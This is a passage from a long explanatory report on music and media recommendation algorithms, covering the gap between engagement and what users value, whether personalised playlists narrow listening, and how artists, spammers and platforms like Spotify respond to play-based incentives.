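None of these experiments directly tried to recommend what people would want on reflection. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried this with news articles. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of a set of articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

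In the main experiment, new participants reacted to 42 posts and then received a recommendation for one more article. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. All scores except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Article chosen for actual preferences | Article chosen for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
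| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

An A/B test that counted clicks would have picked the first model, but readers judged the second a better use of their time. They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for a service that catered to their ideals. However, each person received only one recommendation, and some may have given the answer that sounded respectable, since it is more comfortable to say that personal finance tips were worth the time than that a paternity scandal was.

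Some users notice that what they engage with differs from what they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable posts. The participants blamed the ranking for favouring engagement over quality. When they built a feed for an imaginary person, they prioritised accuracy and diversity but still included entertaining posts. The study deliberately excluded people without such a gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

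### How far this applies to music

The gap may be smaller in music. The clearest failure in the Twitter audit concerned political tweets, and songs have no obvious equivalent of a post that people read because it infuriates them. Readers in Khambatta and colleagues' study enjoyed the articles they were drawn to, even if they didn't feel better off for reading them. Enjoyment is often most of what listeners want from music.

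Background listening also takes up less of her time. The listener in the kitchen can make breakfast while music plays, which she couldn't do while reading a feed, so *W* is lower in the model. If *W* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.6, a song she wants still brings a net benefit of 0.5. At *p* = 0.8, the four extra songs then reduce the session's value by 0.4 in total rather than 4, leaving it at 4.6 rather than 1.

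This reassurance holds only if the alternative to the stale song is silence. If the service could have played her something better, she misses the benefit of that better song each time she hears a stale one, and *W* may be high again. She would hardly call this regret, because she never hears the other playlist.

A listener may also keep listening for a different reason. She has to scroll through a social feed, but a playlist continues until someone stops it, so inertia can keep her listening as impulse would keep her scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues expect autoplay to raise *p* because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to take over, and a playlist is autoplay from beginning to end.

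A service funded by advertising earns more from longer sessions. A service that charges a flat subscription fee does not, so it has one less reason to lengthen them. But the service in the model lengthens sessions because it treats their length as a sign that listeners are happy, not because it earns more from them. A subscription service that judges its playlists by minutes played can make the same mistake.

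There is little direct evidence on regretted or unwanted music listening. For social media, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using it for a time appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. A similar experiment with music streaming would help, as would asking listeners how long they had meant to listen and comparing their answers with the logs. In the model, the difference between intended and actual listening time is *p*/(1 − *p*), which would show how moreish the music is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this difference a target, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted listening.

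The closest evidence for music comes from research on depression. *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening as Indicators of Depression* (2020) describes earlier findings that people at risk of depression may be unable to stop replaying music that worsens their mood. The study then looks for signs of depression risk in Last.fm users' listening histories. In a log, this kind of replaying looks the same as replaying a song out of enjoyment, so a recommender that learns from repeat plays would supply more of the same music. But these are correlations in a vulnerable group. Low mood may well cause the listening, and the findings don't show that recommendations played any part.

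### The case for trusting what people do

Engagement metrics rest on the assumption that people's choices show what they want, which economists call *revealed preference*. The bowl of chips example makes this assumption look weaker than it is.

One argument for trusting listeners' choices over their survey answers is that choosing means giving something up, while answering a survey does not. A listener who says she wants more jazz but skips it whenever it comes on may not like jazz very much. *Headphones on the wire* (2017), a study of streaming logs, gives a small example of such a mismatch. Days of heavy and light listening alternated in the same way however important people said music was in their lives, and the paper remarks that "talk is cheap". But this pattern is only one feature of how people listen, and music can matter a great deal to someone who hears little of it.

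People may also not know the answers to a survey's questions. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points to decades of psychological research showing that people often can't explain their preferences. For example, they know that they like one snack better than another, but not why. The article therefore recommends using both behaviour and stated preferences, along with other clues such as search queries, rather than simply replacing the first with the second. This seems right for playlists, since few people could describe in advance the song that will delight them.

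A deeper objection is that Kleinberg and colleagues assume the reflective self's judgement is the one that counts, and their formula for utility leaves out the impulsive self's pleasure. Suppose each of the four extra songs at *p* = 0.8 gives the listener pleasure worth 0.5. Counting it would raise the value of the session from 1 to 3. A listener who sits down meaning to play Bach and spends an hour on the hits of her school years may have had a good hour. Defining benefit by her considered judgement allows for this, since she can look back on the hour and be glad of it.

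Defenders of engagement can also argue that people return to what they value, and the model supports this. Impulse can prolong a session, but the listener's reflective self decides whether to start one, and she stays away if sessions usually leave her worse off. Return visits should therefore be better evidence of benefit than minutes played, which is partly why some recommenders aim at lasting habits. They are weaker evidence when she makes no real decision to visit, as when she starts the same playlist every morning out of habit.

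Even a listener's deliberate return shows only that she expects to gain something. In the worked example, she comes back whether a session is worth 5 or 1 to her, and she pays the same subscription either way.

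## Do personalised playlists narrow what people hear, and does it matter to them?

A listener can enjoy every song on her playlist and return every morning, yet hear a narrower range of music than she would have found by herself. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term *filter bubble* in 2011 for the shrinking range of things people come across when algorithms choose for them. The evidence on whether recommendations narrow what people consume is fairly good, but there is much less evidence on whether people lose anything by it.

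### One listener and the whole audience

*Individual diversity* is the variety in what one person hears, and *aggregate diversity* is the variety across everyone who uses the service. One can fall while the other rises, even with only four listeners and four genres.

| | Everyone gets the same hits | Everyone gets a personal playlist |
|---|---|---|
| What each person hears | Half jazz, half rock | Only jazz, only rock, only folk or only soul |
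| Genres per person | 2 | 1 |
| Genres across the audience | 2 | 4 |
| Concentration of all plays | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 |

The last row is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each genre's share of plays. It equals 1 if a single genre gets every play, and it falls as plays spread across genres. Each listener's variety can also rise while the variety across the whole audience falls, as would happen if four people who each played a different genre all began to hear the same two.

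Researchers also use the term "aggregate diversity" for two different things, the spread of all listeners' combined plays and the differences between listeners. Suppose two people each play calm and loud music equally, then one switches to only calm music and the other to only loud. The combined plays stay the same, but the two people's listening no longer overlaps. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) measures variety within people as the average variance of each user's listening, and variety between people as the variance of the users' averages. If calm music is scored 0 and loud music 10, the switch lowers the variance within each person from 25 to 0 and raises the variance between them from 0 to 25. When everyone plays the same amount, the two figures always add up to the total variance. A service that only changes who hears which songs therefore can't reduce the average variety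 within listeners without increasing the variety between them.

### Self-chosen and programmed listening on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million listeners in July 2019. They wanted a measure that takes account of how similar songs are. A simple count gives the same score to someone who alternates between two Beatles songs and someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Their measure works like this:

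1. A program reads more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users, and learns to predict each song from the songs around it.
2. In the process it gives every song a vector, a list of 40 numbers. Songs that often share playlists get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The average of the vectors of everything a listener has played, counting every play, is her centre.
4. Her score is the average cosine similarity between the songs she played and her centre.

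Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A listener who plays one song all month scores 1. One who splits her plays equally between two songs whose vectors are at right angles scores 0.71, because her centre lies halfway between them. A high score therefore means narrow listening. Among people who listen a lot, scores cluster around 0.5.

The researchers then scored each subscriber's self-chosen and programmed plays separately. Self-chosen plays came from searches, the subscriber's own collection and playlists that other users had made. Programmed plays came from personalised playlists, radio stations and playlists by Spotify's editors. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was narrower.

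The narrowness of programmed listening may reflect how people use playlists more than how playlists affect them. Someone who puts on a piano playlist for work and picks everything else herself will have narrow programmed listening because she wanted piano music at work. Programmed listening also includes playlists made by human editors, so the result isn't specific to personalisation. Anderson and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people heard more music, and more varied music, after they took up streaming. A subscriber's programmed listening could therefore be narrower than the rest of her streaming but still more varied than what she listened to before she subscribed.

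Still, the scores that engineers use give good reason to expect some narrowing. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) trace it to the fact that standard accuracy scores ignore how few of the recommended items people usually take. Suppose a service suggests ten albums to a listener who has a 60 percent chance of wanting jazz tonight and a 40 percent chance of wanting folk. Ten jazz albums give 6 suitable suggestions on average, while five of each give only 5, so an accuracy score favours all jazz. But if she plans to play just one album, the mixed list always includes a suitable one, while the all-jazz list has none 40 percent of the time.

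The argument is stronger for a screen of suggestions than for a playlist. A listener who can't reach her phone hears all ten tracks, and for her the jazz list contains more suitable music on average. Exposure bias in the service's logs can add to the narrowing.

### Do varied listeners stay because of the variety?

Anderson and colleagues also checked whether tens of millions of people who were subscribers in July 2018 were still active a year later, comparing people who had played similar numbers of tracks. Among the least active, the narrowest listeners left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and the broadest at 5 points above it. Among highly active listeners, the narrowest were 3 points above the average and the broadest 7 points below. Among the most active users of the free version, the broadest listeners were also 35 points more likely than the narrowest to have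 become subscribers a year later.

These are large gaps, but they could arise even if variety had no effect on anyone. Imagine that half of a service's subscribers are music enthusiasts, 90 percent of whom stay whatever they hear, and half are casual listeners, 60 percent of whom stay whatever they hear. Eight in ten enthusiasts listen broadly, compared with two in ten casual listeners. Then:

- retention among broad listeners = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%
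- retention among narrow listeners = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The gap is 18 points, but overall retention would stay at 75 percent if the service gave everyone a broad playlist.

Comparing people with similar numbers of plays removes only some of this problem, because a collector and someone who leaves the radio function on all day may play the same number of tracks. A family that shares an account will look like one listener with very broad taste, and it has more reasons to keep paying. Narrow listening may also result from a subscriber's move to another service, rather than cause it. Someone who has begun to use another service might keep the old one only for her running playlist until she cancels.

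Anderson and colleagues say they don't know whether diverse listening causes people to stay subscribed. One alternative they offer is that engaged music lovers may both listen more widely and keep their subscriptions. They add that an experiment would be hard to design because diverse listening can mean anything from a carefully chosen mixture to a random one, and there is little reason to expect random songs to keep people subscribed.

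A one-week experiment with 540,000 users of the streaming service's free version tested ways of ranking songs, though not the effects of variety. On playlists devoted to single decades, songs were ranked either by popularity or by similarity to the listener's past taste. Compared with ranking by popularity, ranking by similarity raised streams by 26 percent and skips by 3 percent among listeners with narrow taste. Among those with broad taste, streams rose by only 10 percent and skips by 5 percent. A similarity-based recommender evidently has less to offer people with broad taste, and an average across all users would hide this difference.

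### A field experiment with podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on cause, from a two-week podcast experiment on Spotify. It covered 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone had a row labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For 405,401 people, a neural network filled the row with ten podcasts based mainly on the music they had played. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their gender, age group and country.

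Personalised recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent. The share of people who tried any podcast rose from about 4.8 to 6.5 percent, and these additional listeners account for the whole increase in streams.

To measure individual diversity, the researchers used the Shannon entropy of each listener's podcast categories:

entropy = −Σ *s* ln *s*

where *s* is the share of her streams in each category. It is 0 if everything she plays is comedy, and 0.69 if she divides her streams equally between comedy and news. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower in the personalised group. The groups might differ because personalisation drew in different people, so the researchers also estimated the effect on those who would have played a podcast either way. That estimate was almost the same, a fall of 11.3 percent, though it relies on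 age, gender and account age to identify who those people were.

Meanwhile, listeners became less alike. With personal recommendations, their mixes of categories were 6 percent further from the group's average mix, on the researchers' measure. Followers were also spread more evenly across the 200 most-followed podcasts, where the Gini coefficient fell from 0.59 to 0.45. This coefficient is 0 when every podcast has the same number of followers and approaches 1 when one podcast has them all. As in the table of four listeners, individuals' listening became narrower while the audience as a whole became more varied.

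It is harder to tell how much each person's listening narrowed. People who played any podcasts played about one and a half on average during the experiment, which is very little evidence of anyone's range. The score also depends on how podcast makers label their shows. One stream of *World's Best Parents*, which has four category labels, gives an entropy of 1.39, twice the score of someone who plays one comedy show and one news show with a single label each. Holtz and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether people chose a narrower range of podcasts or podcasts with fewer labels.

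Even the direction of the result depends on which people are counted. If people who played no podcasts are included with a score of 0, average entropy rose by 21 percent, because more people played podcasts. For someone who would otherwise have heard no podcasts, a single comedy show adds to the range of what they hear.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and in some cases disappeared. Two weeks of personal recommendations evidently didn't narrow people's listening permanently, but the experiment can't show what several years would do.

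### Netflix and the middle of the catalogue

Two studies of Netflix examine how better recommendations affect the concentration of viewing. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of viewers' choices, using 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans with some 7,000 titles to choose from. They checked the model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent. Its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the switching observed. They then simulated what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one.

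| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method from around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

The older personalised method would concentrate viewing almost as much as a list of hits. Whether personalisation spreads viewing across more titles therefore depends on how well it works. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across the whole catalogue, would barely change in any of the three cases, so most of the difference is in the biggest titles' share of viewing.

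*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Netflix kept one group on a frozen version of its recommender while everyone else received each improvement as it came out. A group kept on an old version to measure lasting effects is called a *holdout*, although Netflix calls this one a holdback.

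The improvements moved recommendations away from the top 5 percent of titles and towards moderately popular ones. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, probably because few people watch those titles, which leaves the recommender little data to learn from. Recommendations became 5.7 percent less concentrated, and plays became 1.2 percent less concentrated. Viewing time rose by 0.37 percent, and the number of different titles per person rose by 1.2 percent.

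In the two Netflix studies and the podcast experiment, good personal recommendations spread an audience over more of the catalogue than a list of hits did. But the effect depends on how a system personalises. Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender reduced aggregate diversity and left individual diversity the same or slightly higher. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports similarly mixed results from experiments in online shops. At the furniture seller Wayfair, personal recommendations increased the diversity of total sales compared with recommending popular items, while a recommender based on recently viewed products reduced it.

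The Spotify and Netflix findings on individual diversity seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Spotify's researchers measured the variety of podcasts each person listened to, which fell, and Netflix's measured the number of titles each person watched, which rose. A viewer who watches six crime dramas instead of five has watched more titles, but not a wider variety. The comparisons also differed, since Spotify's researchers compared personal recommendations with popular ones, and Netflix's compared a good personal recommender with a slightly better one.

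The difference between individual and aggregate diversity also matters for the claim that variety is good for business. Zielnicki and colleagues cite Anderson and colleagues' retention figures as a reason to value the wider spread of viewing on Netflix. But those figures concern the range of each person's listening, and the spread of an audience's total viewing can widen while every viewer's own range shrinks. Even if a wider individual range did cause people to stay, that wouldn't show that a wider spread across the whole audience does.

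### Familiar songs on Discover Weekly

A service that simply aims for variety or new music can also miss what listeners want, because these are proxies too. Random recommendations are about as varied as recommendations can be, but in the Netflix simulation they reduced viewing by 16 percent and barely spread it any wider. A diversity score also would not reveal the problem in the kitchen example, because the listener's autumn favourites might range from funk to Gregorian chant and she would still be tired of them.

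Discover Weekly's 30 songs were originally all meant to be new to the listener. Matthew Ogle, who helped to build the playlist, has given two accounts of how that changed. Lindblom (2015) wrote the earlier one with him, in a November 2015 post on Spotify's engineering blog titled *What made Discover Weekly one of our most successful feature launches*. According to the post, a bug occasionally let "semi-familiar" songs through, and the team left it in because one or two recognisable items seemed to build trust in the playlist.

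A year later Ogle gave the journalist Derek Thompson a fuller version for The Atlantic's *The Four-Letter Code to Selling Just About Anything* (2016). The bug appeared in the first internal test. Everyone reported it, and the team fixed it so that every song was new. Engagement then fell. Ogle thought that a list with no recognisable songs was intimidating, especially for first-time users.

Later versions of the story are more dramatic. In Anecdote's *Spotify bugs bite back*, a podcast episode about storytelling in business, the bug appears after the public launch, and the playlist's popularity "plummeted" when the team fixed it. Ohio University's *Convenient personalization or death of organic discovery?* (2026) quotes a version in which engagement "spiked" when known songs slipped in. Neither of Ogle's accounts gives figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the change was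 large.

Ogle was there, and the two accounts are consistent if the team fixed the bug and then restored it. The story is therefore decent evidence that Spotify's team saw engagement fall and acted on it. It doesn't show how many familiar songs are best, or whether the fall had another cause, such as the playlist's novelty wearing off during the test. The first testers were probably employees, whom Lindblom describes as extreme music fans and a poor guide to users in general. Ogle also reports a fall only in engagement. The story supports a hypothesis that a team could easily check with an A/B test.

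The hypothesis is plausible, because a playlist with a smaller share of new songs can lead people to hear more new songs overall if more people play it. Suppose 40 percent of users would play a weekly list of 30 new songs, while 60 percent would play one with 27 new songs and three familiar ones. If everyone who starts a list hears ten of its songs, chosen evenly, the average across all users would be 4 new songs a week with the first list and 5.4 with the second.

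If three familiar songs raise engagement and ten raise it further, a team that goes by engagement alone will end up with a playlist of old favourites. On a programme from KQED, an American public broadcaster, the journalist Liz Pelly says Spotify users often tell her that their recommendations used to introduce new music and now repeat what they already know. Complaints can also go the other way. In the forum post *Discover Weekly has become unusable*, a subscriber objects to unappealing songs after an update in June 2025.

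### When narrower means worse

Narrower listening harms a listener only if, in her own considered judgement, she would have been better off with a wider range of music. Someone who discovers she loves string quartets and plays little else may be as happy as she has ever been. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), a simulation of how people choose among items they don't yet know, measures diversity separately from welfare, which it defines as the average value users actually get from what they consume.

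None of the experiments described here makes that comparison directly. Holtz and colleagues leave open whether personal recommendations made listeners better or worse off, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about it. Aridor and colleagues come closest. With the improved recommender, people gave 0.57 percent more positive ratings and found 1.3 percent more titles that they watched for at least half an hour. But the share of plays that led to each outcome fell slightly, perhaps because the extra plays were of titles people cared less about. The researchers couldn't establish whether the newly chosen titles suited viewers better or worse.

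For music, a convincing test would randomly give people either a narrower or a wider playlist, with songs that suited them about equally well at the start. It would have to run for a long time because, as Samsun Knight points out, people take years to learn to appreciate a genre, while A/B tests usually last weeks or months. A wider playlist might therefore look worse throughout a three-month test, as listeners skip the unfamiliar music, and show its benefits only later.

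At the end of the experiment, each group could try the other's playlist for a few months and then choose which to keep. If most people from the narrow group kept the wider playlist and wished they had had it sooner, that would be good evidence that the narrow one had harmed them. If they gladly went back to the narrow one, it had changed what they heard without harming them.

The result would be hardest to interpret if both groups preferred what they were used to. Knight argues that platforms may overlook how far their own past recommendations have shaped current preferences, and this test would have the same problem. A listener who has heard no jazz for two years may sincerely not want any, so her contentment is weak evidence that she has lost nothing. People who had listened to both playlists long enough to get used to each would be better judges, though getting used to jazz may take more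 than a few months.

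## What do artists and platforms do once plays decide what gets recommended?

A listener's playlist also depends on which songs exist and on what the service wants her to hear. Because plays lead to exposure and money, musicians, spammers and the service itself all have reasons to change what they do.

Spotify pays for a play once it has lasted 30 seconds. Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, explains how the company usually divides the money. It sets aside a fixed part of its revenue, and each song's owner receives a share of that sum:

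share = the song's paid plays / all paid plays on the service

The payment formula doesn't include song length. An hour of listening has room for about 17 songs of three and a half minutes, or 24 songs of two and a half. Suppose two artists with three-and-a-half-minute songs each get an hour of listening and split the money equally. If one switches to two-and-a-half-minute songs and still gets an hour of listening, her share rises to 58 percent. If the other then does the same, each is back at 50 percent, and listeners get shorter songs that neither artist shortened for musical reasons.

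Recommendations may also encourage shorter songs. Schnidman cites a 2023 account by Singer and Rosenblatt that Spotify's recommender favours songs people finish, and short songs are easier to finish. Schnidman also reports that music executives have confirmed releasing shorter, more danceable songs to suit the recommender.

### Have recommendations made songs shorter?

Songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, have become shorter. Schnidman links the arrival of streaming services in the United States in 2011 to a fall of about 12 seconds, and Spotify's introduction of recommendations in 2015 to a further 24 seconds. But Schnidman's regression records only which technologies existed when a song came out, so the 24-second estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2015.

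To isolate the effect of recommendations, Schnidman built a model of the music market as it was in 2018:

1. A sample of 100,000 Spotify sessions shows how a song's length, tempo and other features affect the chance that someone plays it for 30 seconds instead of skipping it or leaving.
2. The same sessions show how those features affect the chance that someone finishes the song. The model uses this as a stand-in for the chance that Spotify recommends it.
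3. A record company releases a song if its expected revenue over three years exceeds its cost.
4. Schnidman then replaces the recommender and checks which of 749 songs from the Spotify charts would still have been worth releasing.

The estimated influence of recommendations comes from the difference between steps 1 and 2. For a song 68 seconds longer than average, the odds that a listener finishes it are about 17 percent lower, but the odds that she reaches 30 seconds are only 2 to 3 percent lower. Schnidman concludes that the recommender favours shorter songs than listeners do.

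This is the weakest part of the study, because people are more likely to stop a long song for reasons unrelated to the music, such as arriving at work or answering the phone. The difference shows what a recommender would favour if it rewarded completed songs, but not what Spotify's recommender chose.

| Recommendations | Songs still worth releasing | Their average length | Average length of the others | Change in consumer surplus |
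|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 501 of 749 | 210 seconds | 202 seconds | −1.9% |
| By popularity | 297 of 749 | 209 seconds | 206 seconds | −5.3% |

Schnidman writes in the summary that with random recommendations, the songs released would be 8 seconds longer on average. That figure compares the songs that would still be released with those that would not. Compared with the average for all 749 songs, about 207 seconds, the average release would be only about 3 seconds longer. A test of the whole range of lengths found no significant difference between the two groups. Tempo differs far more, at 140 beats per minute for the songs still released and 94 for the others, which suggests that personalised recommendations help slower songs earn enough to be released.

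The model may also leave out the main effect, which is songwriters shortening their songs, for example by cutting the second chorus. In the model, song lengths are fixed and companies decide only whether to release each song.

Consumer surplus here measures how much people gain from having these songs to choose from. By that measure, personalised recommendations leave listeners slightly better off, largely because they make more songs profitable. The size of the gain depends on how the study estimates costs. It doesn't observe them, so it subtracts a typical profit margin of 16.5 to 24.4 percent, depending on the label, from each song's expected revenue. In the model, a song whose revenue falls by about a fifth will therefore tend not to be worth releasing. The study also infers what listeners value from 30-second plays, so a stale song that the listener in the kitchen puts up with would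 count as one she likes.

### Copying the winners

A songwriter who shortens an intro because hits have short intros is copying a feature that went along with success. The CHASE simulation by Gao and colleagues, published in August 2026, repeats this kind of copying many times. It uses texts such as product descriptions and news articles, and each of its 20 rounds works like this:

1. A language model ranks the five to ten documents that compete to answer a query. It does this five times, with the documents in a different order each time, and the program averages the results.
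2. A simple statistical model compares the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length and number of citations. It selects the five features that best predict success.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29 percent of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average, while keeping the facts.

Every five rounds, a third model rates the documents' quality. At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be rated higher. Over the 20 rounds, this correlation fell by 0.07 on average and by 0.11 at most, but remained positive.

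Rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain the fall in correlation. When Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three subject areas with randomly chosen target features, the correlation hardly changed in two and fell by 0.04 in the third, compared with 0.10 when authors copied the winners.

The documents didn't become much more alike, and in one area their average quality rose. The main change was that a document's resemblance to the winners became a less reliable sign of quality. If short intros were once common among songs by confident writers, they could likewise become a less useful signal for a recommender after everyone had adopted them. However, the ranking model in CHASE never changes, whereas a music service can retrain its recommender when a feature stops being useful.

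### Bots and mass-produced tracks

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law becomes a greater threat as the money at stake grows. In its September 2025 statement *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*, Spotify says that its annual music payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and that this money attracts spammers.

Some artists use software to play their own tracks. Suppose a subscription costs $12 a month, 65 percent of that goes to the owners of songs, and a typical subscriber plays 1,000 tracks a month. Each play then earns about 0.8 cents. A bot that plays a 31-second track around the clock for 30 days produces about 83,600 plays. If the service doesn't notice, the bot's owner collects about $650 for a $12 subscription, and nearly all of that money would otherwise have gone to other musicians. The recommender may also count the fake plays as evidence that the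 track is popular.

Others upload so many tracks that a few plays of each add up. Schnidman estimates a median cost of $1.9 million for a song that reaches Spotify's Top 200, while an AI music generator can produce a track for almost nothing. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) describes the Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated act that reached nearly a million Spotify listeners within a few weeks, although human artists often wait six months to a year for results. Cheap production isn't a problem in itself. In AFP's *AI to spur more music creativity, not a threat* (2025), Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, says he is mostly optimistic and expects AI to encourage more people to make music.

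On 20 October 2026 Spotify announced that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations that year because it considered them spam or "slop". According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), Spotify stops suggesting an excluded track, but someone who looks for it may still be able to play it. Separately, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million tracks altogether for serious or repeated violations of its rules.

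The announcement didn't specify the period for these removals. In September 2025, Spotify had already reported removing more than 75 million tracks over the previous 12 months, so the later figure may include many of the same tracks. Both figures count tracks rather than plays, so they don't show how much of this material people were hearing.

Spotify says it studied tracks that people skipped, ignored or said they didn't want, and concluded that these were "consistently" tracks it had identified as slop or spam (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). This doesn't show that people reject most spam, since a generated piano piece on a sleep playlist might get no skips and no complaints. Spotify's filter therefore also needs its other evidence, which includes upload patterns, track details and AI detection tools from other companies.

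A service can reduce a track's exposure, its royalties or both. Spotify announced in August 2026 that by default it would not recommend music from "AI Personas", artist profiles that don't represent a real person, though listeners who follow such profiles may still be recommended their music. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Spotify still pays standard royalties on legitimate plays of AI-generated tracks, while Tidal pays nothing for tracks made entirely by AI. Deezer keeps such tracks out of recommendations and lets users hide them. Removing a track from recommendations does little to stop bots from playing it, because they don't need a recommendation to find it.

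Services can also change which plays count. Taylor (2023) reported that Spotify was cutting royalties for rain sounds, white noise and similar recordings, and Schnidman notes that some types of track must now play longer before they earn money. If the bot's track had to play for two minutes instead of 31 seconds, the bot could produce only about a quarter as many paid plays. A longer minimum would also disadvantage musicians who write very short pieces for artistic reasons.

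### When the service has its own preferences

Even without spam, a service may want listeners to play some tracks more than their tastes alone would suggest. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, the Spotify experiment with 600,000 personalised playlists, tested two ways to increase those plays. Spotify randomly assigned users in more than 150 countries to three groups. All three groups had the same model, which predicts what a listener will play next. For two of the groups, a program also gave certain "designated" tracks a bonus.

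| Version | Designated tracks' share of streams | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | baseline | baseline |
| Fixed bonus | +3.60% | +0.42% |
| Adjustable bonus | +5.44% | +0.16% |

These are relative changes, so the adjustable bonus would raise a share of 20 percent to about 21.1 percent. That version didn't reduce total minutes played.

The adjustable bonus depends on how many designated tracks the playlist already contains. For a ten-track playlist with a target of four, one version of the formula is

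bonus = e<sup>−(*d* − 0.4*k*)</sup>

where *k* is the number of places already filled and *d* is the number of designated tracks in them. The bonus starts at 1. Suppose every designated track has a predicted relevance of 0.3 and every other track 0.7. A designated track takes first place with a total of 1.3. The bonus then drops to 0.55, which is still enough for another to take second place with 0.85. After that it drops to 0.30, and an ordinary track wins third place by 0.70 to 0.60. The program therefore puts designated tracks near the top and returns to the listener's taste once it is ahead of its target.

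The engineers say the improvement over the fixed bonus had "zero cost to user satisfaction", but they report only minutes and skips. A listener whose phone is in the next room may not skip a designated track they dislike, so neither figure would change. It's also possible that most people liked these tracks just as much. The experiment shows that a service can redirect some listening with almost no visible effect on its usual metrics, so those metrics provide little protection if the redirection is bad for listeners.

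Whether it was bad depends partly on which tracks were designated, and the engineers withheld that "for sensitivity reasons". They say this kind of objective can represent novelty, diversity or a quota for a category of music. The formula would be the same for a quota for new local artists and a quota for cheaper music.

### Cheaper music and paid promotion

*Mood Machine* (2025), by Liz Pelly, reports that Spotify had a programme called Perfect Fit Content, in which production companies supplied Spotify with background music on cheaper terms, and that this music filled many of its mood playlists. Spotify has denied encouraging staff to add such tracks to playlists or creating fake artists.

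Spotify does have the incentive Pelly describes. If it owes song owners a fixed share of its revenue, replacing one ordinary song with another saves no money, but replacing it with a track that has a lower royalty rate can. Schnidman cites a theoretical model by Bourreau and Gaudin (2022) in which a platform steers listeners towards songs with lower royalties, even when those songs suit them less well. The model supports the logic of the accusation but isn't evidence of what Spotify did.

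Reasons other than cost can also lead a playlist to depart from what would get the most plays. Schnidman summarises a study which found that the editors of Spotify's New Music Friday playlist ranked songs by women and songs from independent labels higher than the songs' later popularity would justify. So an unexpectedly high position doesn't prove that a song was cheap.

Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels explicitly trade royalties for exposure. They choose songs to get extra weight in settings such as radio and autoplay, and Spotify keeps 30 percent of the recording royalties from those songs' plays there. An artist needs about 43 percent more plays in those settings to break even, since 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. As with shorter songs, a choice that makes sense for each artist can leave all of them worse off. If every competing artist joins, nobody gains exposure over the others and they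 all earn 30 percent less from those plays.

Critics compare Discovery Mode to payola, the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. Spotify replies that artists pay nothing in advance, that it doesn't guarantee them plays, and that it stops promoting songs that listeners don't respond to. This is a good answer to the charge that it forces unpopular music on people, but less convincing as evidence that listeners lose nothing, because a promoted song can perform well enough to stay while replacing one they would have liked more. The experiment with designated tracks suggests that minutes listened and skips might barely change when this happens. A direct test would ask listeners whether they preferred playlists with or without the extra weight, without telling them which was which.

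### Telling the problems apart

Suppose the listener in the kitchen starts to hear more forgettable piano pieces. Her playlist could have got worse in three quite different ways.

| Problem | How the piano pieces got there | How to check | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned metric | She let a few of them play, and the recommender took this for approval. | See whether they disappear when the recommender ignores plays she probably wasn't paying attention to. | A better measure of what she values |
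| Gamed metric | Someone uploaded hundreds of near-copies and used bots to play them. | Look for suspicious accounts and patterns of uploads. | Detection, removal and less pay for fake plays |
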